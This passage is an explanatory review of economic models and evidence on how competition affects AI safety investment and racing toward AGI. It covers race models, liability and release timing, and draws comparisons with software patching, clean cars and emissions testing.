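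Liability could help with harm to third parties, because a developer that has to compensate victims saves money by preventing harm. This would make safety research worth more to the developer even if no customer cared about safety. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether existing law can do this for AI. Victims may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, and the developer shares responsibility with the companies that build on its model and the people who use it.

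Safety research may also help a developer hire and keep good researchers, if they prefer to work for a company that takes safety seriously. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post that is highly critical of Anthropic, argues that the company wants to keep its staff and is therefore under strong pressure to appear to share their values. Employees can see much of what the company does, so they are harder to mislead than customers.

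Anthropic's plan can work fully only if rivals follow, and they may be slow to do so. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta published a safety framework, a document on how it would manage serious risks, 17 months after Anthropic did. The post accepts that such a race can improve safety, but argues that it won't get every developer to adopt safe enough practices. Anthropic has since weakened its own framework. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that the company will no longer delay a risky model if it believes it isn't ahead of its competitors.

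The plan makes the whole industry safer only if rivals copy Anthropic's safety work, but once they do, the work no longer sets Anthropic apart. A 17-month delay in copying is bad for the public, but it gives the leader more time to profit from being ahead.

### The model with a smaller prize

The two-firm model can illustrate what happens when safety research pays little and rivals copy it easily. Suppose a firm that is ahead on safety earns a profit, π₁, of 0.1 instead of the 0.5 used earlier, while the copying rate, h, stays at 0.3 a year. These numbers are invented, and nobody has estimated either for safety research. With these values, the formulas of Aghion and colleagues give the following results, where Δ is the strength of competition.

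| | Δ = 0.5 (full collusion) | Δ = 0.75 | Δ = 1 (no collusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research by each level firm, n₀ | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Research by a laggard, n₋₁ | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Share of time level | 61% | 50% | 42% |
| Innovations per year, I | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| – from research | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| – from free copying | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

As before, competition leads level firms to do more research and laggards to do less. But total innovation now rises with competition throughout, instead of peaking and then falling. In this model, innovation peaks when firms are level a third of the time. Here they are level 42% of the time even without collusion, so they never reach that peak. Level firms do so little research that one seldom gets ahead, and when one does, the other usually catches up by copying. Discouraging laggards from doing research therefore reduces total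 innovation very little.

About three quarters of the increase in the total flow comes from copying. Innovation from research rises by only 9%, from 0.21 to 0.23 a year, with nearly all of the rise coming before Δ reaches 0.75.

Firms also do very little research. With a prize of 0.1, each level firm spends about a tenth of what it spent with a prize of 0.5. Without copying, its spending would fall only in proportion to the prize, to a fifth. The industry improves on the best existing method about once every six years under full collusion and once every five years without it, compared with about once every two and a half years with the larger prize.

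The example suggests that the size of the prize could matter much more than the strength of competition. At full collusion, raising the prize from 0.1 to 0.5 almost triples innovation from research, while removing the collusion raises it by 9%. If the prize were zero, neither firm would do any research, however strong competition was.

Whether the curve has a peak, however, depends on the numbers chosen. With the same small prize and a copying rate of 0.1, the inverted U returns and peaks at a Δ of about 0.61. The example therefore doesn't show that competition always increases safety research, or that AI developers are on a rising curve.

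The example treats safety as if it were sold separately. Real developers earn most of their money from models that customers choose partly for other reasons, and two companies may be equal in capability but far apart in safety. It also leaves out the benefit to outsiders, so it can't show how much safety research would be enough.

### Safety investment in a supply chain

Many people use AI through products that other companies build on a developer's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this arrangement, with one provider selling access to its model to several competing firms. The paper's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

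The provider first decides how much to spend making its model safer. It then bargains with each agency over a fee, and each agency decides how much additional safety training to pay for. Finally, the agencies compete for customers. An agency whose chatbot causes trouble loses money through fines or damage to its reputation, while the provider pays nothing directly.

Tsoy measures safety investment by the number of examples used in training. The cost of serving one customer, including the cost of accidents, is

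c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

The agency adds k examples of its own to the provider's n. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's examples are less relevant to the agency's business. Accidents cost more when b is larger, and extra examples prevent them faster when β is larger. The cost a is what the agency would pay even with a perfectly trained model.

An agency buys examples until another one would cost as much as it saves. If each costs λ, this happens when its total, k + n^ρ, reaches

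kₘ = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

A is how much the agency's profit falls when its cost per customer rises. If the provider has already supplied more than kₘ, the agency adds nothing.

Competition affects an agency's incentive to invest in safety in two ways. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. The industry as a whole gains less than the agency does, because the rivals lose sales. Competing agencies therefore invest more in safety than they would if they maximized their combined profit. This resembles the escape-competition effect. But competition also leaves each agency with fewer sales and a thinner margin, so it gains less from lowering its cost per customer.

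The next table applies Tsoy's formulas with β set to 1 and everything else the same across rows. An investment of 100 is what an agency would choose if its service didn't compete with the others.

| Agencies | Similarity of their services (0 to 1) | Investment each agency chooses | Investment that maximizes combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 92 | 80 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 93 | 69 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 76 | 50 |
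| 5 | 0.9 | 74 | 36 |

Tsoy finds that competition generally raises safety investment, by which he means that competing agencies always invest more than the amount that would maximize their combined profit. But they invest less than agencies with no competitors, and five competing agencies invest less than two. As the agencies' services become more similar, investment first falls and then rises slightly, so the curve is a shallow U rather than an inverted one.

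The provider may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry. Its safety work helps every agency, but it pays for the work before it negotiates fees and then gets only part of the benefit. Suppose extra training costs $3 million and is worth $1 million to each of five agencies. If the provider can bargain for half of each agency's gain, it would collect only $2.5 million, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be better off paying for it together, but each negotiates alone.

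Having more agencies as customers reduces this problem because the provider can charge them all for the same work. With enough agencies, the provider may invest so much that the agencies stop doing safety training themselves. Total investment can therefore fall as the first few agencies enter the market, then rise once there are many.

Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If the law only moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, safety doesn't change, because the provider recovers the money through higher fees. New liability directly encourages safety by making accidents more expensive, but it also makes the business less profitable, which weakens the incentive to invest. The direct effect outweighs the indirect one if safety training can prevent most of the harm.

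The part most relevant to competition among frontier developers is a short appendix on markets with several providers. Tsoy argues that the option of switching to another provider would lower fees without changing safety investment. However, he suggests assigning agencies to providers, for instance at random, before the providers choose how much to invest. A provider then can't win customers by being safer, and the escape-competition argument requires that it can. So the result doesn't show that competition between developers has no effect on safety. Buying more training examples is also mostly safety effort, not research.

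Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. A travel agency can learn from small accidents and weigh their cost against the cost of preventing them. A catastrophe might come without earlier accidents to learn from, and could do far more damage than the companies responsible could pay for. The profit motive that leads an agency to fix its chatbot's bad advice would then be much too weak to make companies take enough precautions.

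## What happens when safety and speed draw on the same resources?

Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, but race models are mainly about them. In these models, several developers compete to build a very powerful AI system first because the winner gets a large prize. Each can go faster by giving up some safety, and if one causes a catastrophe, the others suffer too.

In the two-firm model behind the inverted-U, a firm can get ahead only through research or luck, and its success harms only its rival. In a race model, a firm can also get ahead by being less careful. Stronger competition might then increase capability research, as the escape-competition effect predicts, while making the resulting systems more dangerous.

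Most race models treat safety as protection for the developer's own system, which describes safety effort better than safety research.

### The first race model

Most later models cite the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

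A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose the teams don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so it gains se by winning instead, and the change brings it εse/µ on average. However, the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its project is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

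s = µ/(en)

If this is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Adding teams reduces safety because a team's precautions matter only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win against more rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 0.5.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, five teams |
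|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

When µ is 1, the weakest possible team can make up its whole disadvantage by dropping all precautions. When µ is 6, dropping them makes up only a sixth of the disadvantage, so cutting safety is much less useful and disasters are rarer.

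More teams usually mean more risk, with one exception in the table. If teams know only their own capability and µ is high, only weak teams take risks. The winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with fewer, so the risk is lower.

Knowing about rivals can also make the race more dangerous. Suppose the best team leads the second-best by Δ and has safety s. The second team can accept defeat, with an expected payoff of s(1 − e), or it can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win. It accepts defeat only if s is no more than Δ/e, so a leader that chooses more safety than that will be overtaken. When e is 0.5, a lead of 0.5 allows full safety, but a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

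A close rival therefore has opposite effects on innovation and safety. Level firms do the most research in the inverted-U model, but in the model where safety and speed draw on the same resources, the winner is least safe when the teams are almost level. OpenAI and Anthropic were close together in 2026, which suggests rapid innovation under the first model and danger under the second.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

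*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays its arrival at AGI.

If the industry has a fixed pool of resources, dividing it among more firms shifts more of it from safety to speed. One possible reason, based on Armstrong and colleagues' model, is that a firm with many rivals is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter. Because the pool doesn't grow, safety gets fewer resources in total as well as a smaller share. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

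Once the number of firms exceeds what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call a critical market size, the risk of doom is so high that the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative for a firm. Firms still race above this size.

Suppose, for example, that safe AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner and nothing to the other firms, while a catastrophe costs every firm the equivalent of $150 billion. If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, the winner expects to lose $25 billion. But a firm that lets someone else win expects to lose $75 billion, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. Winning is $50 billion better than losing, even though both are worse than having no AGI. The critical market size here is the number of firms at which the chance of catastrophe passes 40%.

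The argument depends on how much the risk of catastrophe would fall if a firm dropped out. If two firms are equally likely to win, each expects to lose $50 billion by racing. If one firm's departure would cut the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 20%, leaving would reduce its expected loss to $30 billion, so it would do better to leave. A firm has this reason to continue only if it thinks its rivals would be nearly as dangerous without it.

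*The Suicide Region* (2025), another model of the race to AGI, concludes that the race stops only if developers bear the cost of ruin themselves, and derives how much private liability that would take. In the example, the $150 billion loss doesn't affect which outcome a firm prefers, because the firm suffers it whoever causes it. An extra penalty for the firm that causes the catastrophe would change that preference if it were large enough. At a 50% risk, winning would stop being attractive once the penalty passed $100 billion. But a firm can't pay more than it owns, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no court to enforce the penalty.

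In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of doom once AGI arrives also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. According to an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as on capability. In that case, limiting access to computing power to make AGI safer could do the opposite. With too many firms, extra resources make the race more dangerous.

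Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. In the model, a cautious public developer can also help, since it could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to be more careful. These results are theoretical and don't show whether the nine or so developers near the frontier in 2026 were too many.

### How much risk must a month's delay remove?

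Gan (2026) looks at speed more directly in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, each lab decides what share of its computing power to use for capability research during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all of them.

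If there is no catastrophe, each lab is worth B, and the winner also gets a prize Π. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival to the prize by e^κ, or about 1.08 when κ is 0.075.

A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 12% over a year, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. The "hurdle" is the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard that makes a lab willing to wait another month.

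A lab that arrives a month earlier gets its profits sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate, r. It also has a better chance of the prize, which adds κ(N − 1)/N × Π/(Π + NB), where N is the number of labs. Against this, the lab weighs the extra danger. In Gan's main version, each lab contributes one Nth of the industry's hazard, so when one of three labs speeds up, the industry's risk rises by only a third as much as it would if all three did. Multiplying the lab's gain by N gives the hurdle:

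Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

This combines three reasons to race. The first is discounting, which makes even a single lab slightly impatient. The second is the "hazard externality", the part of the danger that a lab ignores because it falls on its rivals. The third is the contest, the value of taking the prize from someone else. The table uses r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and Π = 3B.

| Labs | Discounting | Hazard externality | Contest | Hurdle per month |
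|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0 | 0 | 0.25% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 1.0% | 11.3% | 12.5% |

A single lab would wait another month if doing so reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. One of three racing labs would wait only for a reduction 33 times as large. An agreement binding all the labs would return the threshold to 0.25 percentage points, because they would reach each stage together and none could take the prize from another by moving faster.

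Gan also works out how fast the labs would go.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These numbers describe a scenario and don't estimate how dangerous AI is. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then picks the κ that makes them do so. The contest has to be powerful in his results because the labs wouldn't otherwise race that fast. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the hurdle for three labs falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. If that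 chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes them choose the assumed speed.

In this model, each lab spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety, so any extra for capability research comes from what it would have used to serve customers. Going faster still hurts safety research, because the lab has fewer months in which to learn.

Better safety research also encourages labs to go faster. If safety research produced knowledge 25% more quickly and the labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the chance would fall only to 66%, which is about a quarter less of a reduction.

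According to Gan, publishing every capability finding immediately would remove the reason to race, because no lab could get ahead. In the inverted-U model, easy copying weakens neck-and-neck firms' incentive to innovate for the same reason. In practice, publication would help less, since labs could delay it or keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

The models differ on whether one careful firm can slow down the others. According to the Harris School's article, competitors should slow down too if a firm can convincingly commit to more safety. In Gan's scenario, when one of three labs almost stops capability research, the others only reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A rule binding all three would reduce it about four times as much. Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026 to leave the hurdle unchanged,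 because it doesn't limit speed.

### Why three labs can be the worst number

In Gan's main version, adding a lab makes every other lab less dangerous. With two labs, each contributes half the industry's hazard, and with five, each contributes a fifth. This lets him separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of having more dangerous projects, but it's an odd description of real labs, since OpenAI's model doesn't become safer when another company starts training one.

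Gan therefore tries a second version in which each lab's hazard stays the same however many labs there are. He sets it at a third of the total for three labs. The contest part of the hurdle is then

3κ(1 − 1/N) × Π/(Π + NB)

The fraction 1 − 1/N is the chance that a rival would otherwise win the prize. It rises quickly at first and then levels off as labs are added. It is a half with two labs, two thirds with three and four fifths with five. The other fraction is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to lose in a catastrophe. It shrinks with each new lab, because the lab adds its own value B to the total while the prize stays the same. With Π = 3B, the contest part rises from 6.75% a month with two labs to 7.5% with three, then falls to 7.2% with four and 6.75% with five.

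The contest part is largest at 1 + √(1 + Π/B) labs, where Π is the prize and B is a lab's other value, so a larger prize moves the peak to a higher number of labs. If the prize were eight times a lab's other value, the peak would be at four labs.

Polborn (2025), a co-author of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, presents an earlier model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. Its worst case is two developers. Each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. Since the least restricted system determines the danger, a developer gains nothing by being more careful than its most reckless rival. In equilibrium, they are all equally reckless.

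A third developer makes the race slightly safer because a small increase in recklessness is less likely to beat two rivals than one. In Polborn's numerical example, the prize is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe. If the contest moderately favours stronger systems, the formula gives a 6.7% chance of catastrophe with two developers and 6.1% with three in the safest equilibrium. All developers being completely reckless is also an equilibrium, and it is the only one if even a small advantage nearly always wins the prize.

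Polborn's and Gan's results are similar because, apart from a constant, the number of developers enters both models through the same expression. Polborn assumes that the prize is worth no more to a developer than avoiding catastrophe, which makes two developers the worst case. Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times a lab's other value, which makes three the worst case.

### When can two firms agree to pause?

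In the models so far, firms choose their speed or safety once, but real developers can watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, rises at a constant rate g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. Both firms are in danger whenever the more advanced one is above the threshold.

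A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, while its rival's full-speed progress reduces it at rate β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both advance only as fast as safety does, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger. Starting from the threshold, both firms therefore do better by holding back together if the hazard from racing is more than

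(1 − g)(α − β)

For example, suppose racing raises both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety advances at half their top speed. Slowing to the pace of safety lowers their profit growth by 5 percentage points a year, which is worthwhile if racing would carry a hazard of more than 5% a year. Because the danger rises over a long race, the model averages it into a single "effective hazard" for this comparison.

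Even then, each firm might do better by racing while the other waits. When the hazard is low, racing is the only one of these two patterns that the firms can sustain. At intermediate levels, firms will race if they expect each other to race, but can hold back if they expect restraint. When the hazard is high, only restraint can last. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour restraint, but faster safety progress alone may not end the race.

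Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that knowing about rivals generally increases the danger, because their teams can't respond to one another once the race has started. A team in that position mainly uses the information to judge how little safety it can get away with. When firms can respond, each can also use it to check that the other is holding back.

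### Releasing early, or letting a rival go first

Competition can also make a developer wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms, each with an AI system that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system now or test it privately and decide later. Private tests are imperfect, while a release shows everyone whether the system is safe. A firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market and can withdraw the product if it turns out to be dangerous.

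The advantage of releasing first can cause a race to the bottom, in which both firms release systems they would have held back if they had maximized their combined profit. This is more likely if the two systems use similar methods, because if one is safe, the other probably is too. A firm that waits will therefore probably face a successful rival with a head start.

But similar methods also let each firm learn from a rival's release. If OpenAI released a new kind of system and it caused no harm, Anthropic would learn something about its own system without taking the risk. Each firm may then wait for the other to go first. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry" because the firms would earn more together if both released early and learned from the results.

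The problem depends on how likely the systems are to be unsafe. At low risk, the firms may release too early. At higher risk, they may wait for each other, and at very high risk neither releases early, whether or not they compete. In some cases, there are two possible outcomes, and a firm releases early only because it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".

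These models come closest to the economics of safety research when a firm waits for a rival's results, since each firm would like the other to produce the knowledge. But here a firm produces that knowledge by exposing the public to a system that may be unsafe.

### An experiment with falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple AI race. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

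Unsafe choices increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. A player who always chose unsafe development faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose unsafe development about equally often at 60% and 90%.

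They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onward. The clearest was that a player's odds of making an unsafe choice rose by a factor of about 1.8 if their opponent had just made one. This held in several versions of the analysis.

After a round in which both players chose safe development, being one step further behind also seemed to raise the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). When a player had been the only one to make an unsafe choice in the previous round, the estimates instead imply that being ahead slightly increased the odds of another. These findings were exploratory, so another experiment would need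 to confirm them.

Fernández Domingos and Han kept the level of competition the same in every race, so they didn't test whether stronger competition makes people act less safely. The danger also fell only on the player who took the risk, and people might be either more careful or less careful when deciding whether to endanger others.

The behaviour still differs from that of laggards in the inverted-U model, who do less research as competition increases. Laggards have to pay for research upfront, whereas an unsafe choice in the experiment immediately paid the player more and also moved them forward. Its cost came later, and only if the player won or tied.

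A real developer that fell behind might show both responses at once, cutting its total research budget because it expected less profit and cutting testing to release its next model sooner. The effect on the industry's safety would depend on how far behind it was. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can be careful when its rival is far behind but has to hurry when the rival is close.

### A steady decline or a turning point?

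The inverted-U measures competition by how much rivalry reduces firms' profits. None of these models uses that measure. The nearest equivalents are how much teams mind losing (e in Armstrong and colleagues' model) and how strongly the prize favours the leader (κ in Gan's and a similar number in Polborn's). Increasing any of these makes developers less safe or has no effect, so there is no turning point.

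The effect of adding developers depends on a model's assumptions. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms share a fixed pool of resources, and safety declines steadily as more firms join. In Gan's main version, an extra lab makes the others' projects less dangerous, and each lab's hurdle keeps rising as labs are added. If each lab instead brings its own fixed danger, the hurdle rises and then falls, because a lab in a crowded race gains less by hurrying.

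With such a turning point, safety follows a U rather than an inverted U, because developers are most reckless with two or three rivals in the race and become more careful as others join. The public may not benefit from the added caution. In Gan's second version, labs slow down as their number grows beyond three, but there are more labs that could cause a catastrophe, and the total risk still rises in all his calculations, which go up to five labs.

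These models also leave out the chance to win business by being safer, an incentive for safety investment in Tsoy's model. A race model that gave some of the prize to the safest developer might produce a different curve.

### The careless monopolist

Safety can follow an inverted U only if a developer with no competition neglects it, which most race models rule out. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a single team would win whatever it did and so would have no reason to cut safety. A single developer in Polborn's model is safer than two rivals, and a single lab in Gan's has the lowest hurdle. All three developers are careful because they have nobody to beat and a catastrophe would destroy something they value.

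A real monopolist might be careless for reasons these models omit. Its customers couldn't leave for a safer product, and much of the harm might fall on people who weren't customers.

Choi and colleagues do model a monopolist that bears only part of the harm. Its decision about when to release a system matches society's interests only if

(harm to others)/(the firm's liability) = (benefit to consumers)/(the firm's profit)

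Suppose a safe system would bring the firm $1 billion in profit and consumers $3 billion in benefits, while an unsafe one would do $40 billion of harm in total. The firm gets a quarter of the total benefit, so it would make the right decision if it also had to pay a quarter of the harm, or $10 billion. If its liability were only $2 billion, it would be too willing to release the system early.

In Choi and colleagues' model, competition doesn't correct this by rewarding the safer firm. It can make matters worse by starting a race to release first. It could help only indirectly, when each firm delays its release and waits for the other to take the risk. Choi and colleagues call that delay a failure because it reduces the firms' combined profit, but the public could be better off if the firms would otherwise have released a dangerous system too early.

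## How has competition affected safety and quality in other industries?

Economists have measured how competition affects safety, or quality that bears on safety, in industries with longer records than AI's. Their results differ, and much of the difference seems to come from what customers want and whether they can tell if they are getting it. Competition makes firms try harder to please customers, which improves safety if customers want a safe product and can recognise one. When the firms are inspectors and their customers want leniency, competition makes the inspections more lenient. In airlines and banking, profit affects safety more directly, because it pays for precautions and gives owners something to lose.

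Most of these studies measure safety effort or its results, such as the time a company takes to repair a fault or the number of accidents. Only the study on clean cars measures research.

### Security patches

Software companies release patches to repair flaws that attackers could exploit. Customers want patches quickly and can see when one arrives, so competition should speed them up. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, using flaws shared by several companies' products. They examined how the time each company took to release a patch varied with the number of other companies that shared the flaw and whether those companies sold in the same market.

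The results supported both a direct effect from rivals with the same flaw and an indirect effect from companies in other markets, which weren't competing for the same customers. The indirect effect likely occurs because attackers learn where the flaw is from the first patch, which puts every other product that contains it at greater risk.

Publicly disclosing a software flaw can speed up the patch even without a rival. *An Empirical Analysis of Vendor Response to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2005) found that disclosing a flaw before a patch existed made the company 137% more likely to release one. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

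Patching speed is only part of a program's security, because each patch repairs a fault that was there when the program went on sale. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) uses a theoretical model to compare a monopolist with two competing firms. The monopolist releases its program later than would be best for society, but with fewer bugs. When there are two firms, the one whose program is worth more to customers always releases earlier than the monopolist would, and with more bugs. It also spends more on patching them, so a study that looked only at patches would record an improvement.

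Customers may well prefer the early release, since they can use the program sooner. But selling first and fixing later works only for faults that do little damage before the fix arrives.

Evidence from web browsers complicates the idea that competition helps when customers want security. Browsers are free, so their makers compete on quality and earn money from advertising. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) examines how quickly browser makers released security patches. In earlier versions of the study, which covered about ten years of patches, makers responded faster when the market was more concentrated, although the effect was weaker for a maker that was too dominant.

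One possible explanation is that writing a patch costs about the same for ten million users as for a billion, so a company with more users benefits more from each patch. The same reasoning might apply to Microsoft, which dominated PC software when it began its security programme in 2002. A large market share can therefore encourage security work for reasons unrelated to escaping competition.

### Clean cars

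A cleaner car mostly benefits people other than its driver, but some drivers will pay more for one. In *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023) adapted the two-firm model to study how competition affects research into cleaner technology when customers care about pollution.

In their version, an innovation makes a car γ times cleaner, and δ measures how much customers care. A firm that leads by one innovation can charge more only because customers value the lower emissions, so its profit is 1 − γ^(−δ). With Δ again standing for the strength of competition, a firm's research is

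z = (Δ/κ)(1 − γ^(−δ))

Here z is the chance that the research succeeds in a given period, and a higher κ means research costs more. The next table applies the formula to an innovation that halves emissions, with κ set to 1.

| How much customers care, δ | Research at full collusion | Research with no collusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Ending collusion doubles clean research if customers care at all about how clean products are. Firms do more of this research where customers care more, so doubling it adds more there. If customers don't care, firms do no clean research with or without collusion.

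The curve never turns down because the model has no discouraged laggards. Both firms can freely use the best technology of the previous period, so they always start level. We therefore can't use the model to determine whether clean research follows an inverted U. Its useful prediction is that competition and customers' concern strengthen each other.

More clean research also doesn't guarantee less pollution, since competition lowers prices and people buy more cars. When δ is 1 in the example, ending collusion doubles clean research but raises total pollution by 43%. If research cost 45% less, pollution would instead fall by about 18%. Total harm from AI could similarly rise if competition led to more safety research but also to much wider use of the models.

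To test the prediction, Aghion and colleagues used patents from 7,060 firms in the car sector. They counted patents on electric and hydrogen cars as clean and those on combustion engines as dirty, and compared 1998–2002 with 2008–2012. Surveys in 25 countries measured how willing people were to pay to protect the environment. For each firm, they averaged the countries' answers, giving more weight to countries where the firm had filed more of its earlier patents. They measured competition by profit margins, as studies of the inverted-U do.

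At average levels of competition, a one-standard-deviation increase in customers' environmental concern was associated with clean patents growing 16% faster than dirty ones, and 20% faster where competition was one standard deviation stronger. Competition by itself had almost no effect on this gap.

The extra four percentage points are better evidence of a shift towards clean research than of an increase in it. About two thirds of the shift came from the change in dirty patents, and the effect on clean patents alone wasn't statistically significant. A separate analysis by firm and country found the opposite, with a significant rise in clean patents and no significant change in dirty ones. Competition seems to increase the clean share of research where customers care, but its effect on the amount of clean research is less certain.

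The study also adds one to each patent count before taking logarithms, a method Campbell and Mau criticised in the work on Chinese imports. The problem could be serious here because firms averaged only 0.78 clean patents in the first period. A check using the clean share of patents found an effect in the same direction, but the result was only borderline significant.

### Vehicle emissions tests

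Drivers who take an old car for an emissions test usually want it to pass, regardless of how much it pollutes. In New York State, private garages carry out the tests at a price set by the state, so they can compete by being lenient but not by charging less. A garage that passes a car may keep its owner as a repair customer for years, while an owner whose car fails is 11% less likely to return for the next year's test.

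*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each additional facility within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points. Only about 7% of cars fail, so for each additional facility, roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The estimate rose to 0.09 points after allowing for the neighbourhood and the car's model, age and mileage.

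A garage's first nearby rival had about three times the average effect on its pass rate. Each further rival added less, but pass rates kept rising until there were about six rivals. There was no sign that moderate competition made garages stricter than no competition did.

Cars in crowded areas might pass more often for innocent reasons, such as better maintenance. Several comparisons make this unlikely:

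- Some facilities test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Their pass rates didn't rise with the number of facilities nearby.
- A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, which also resets some of its self-checks. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from 2000 or earlier but only one on newer cars, so this trick was easier with older ones. An extra rival raised older cars' pass rates by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer cars.
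- Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch facilities, and competition had no significant effect on whether their cars passed.

New facilities also responded about four times as strongly to each rival as established ones did. Bennett and colleagues suggest that newcomers with few regular customers used leniency to attract more because they couldn't offer a lower price. This runs against the usual hope that new competitors will raise standards.

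The total effect of competition was modest. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, based on an older type of test, estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. If fraud was anywhere near as common with the newer test, adding or removing one competing garage would make little difference to the amount of fraud.

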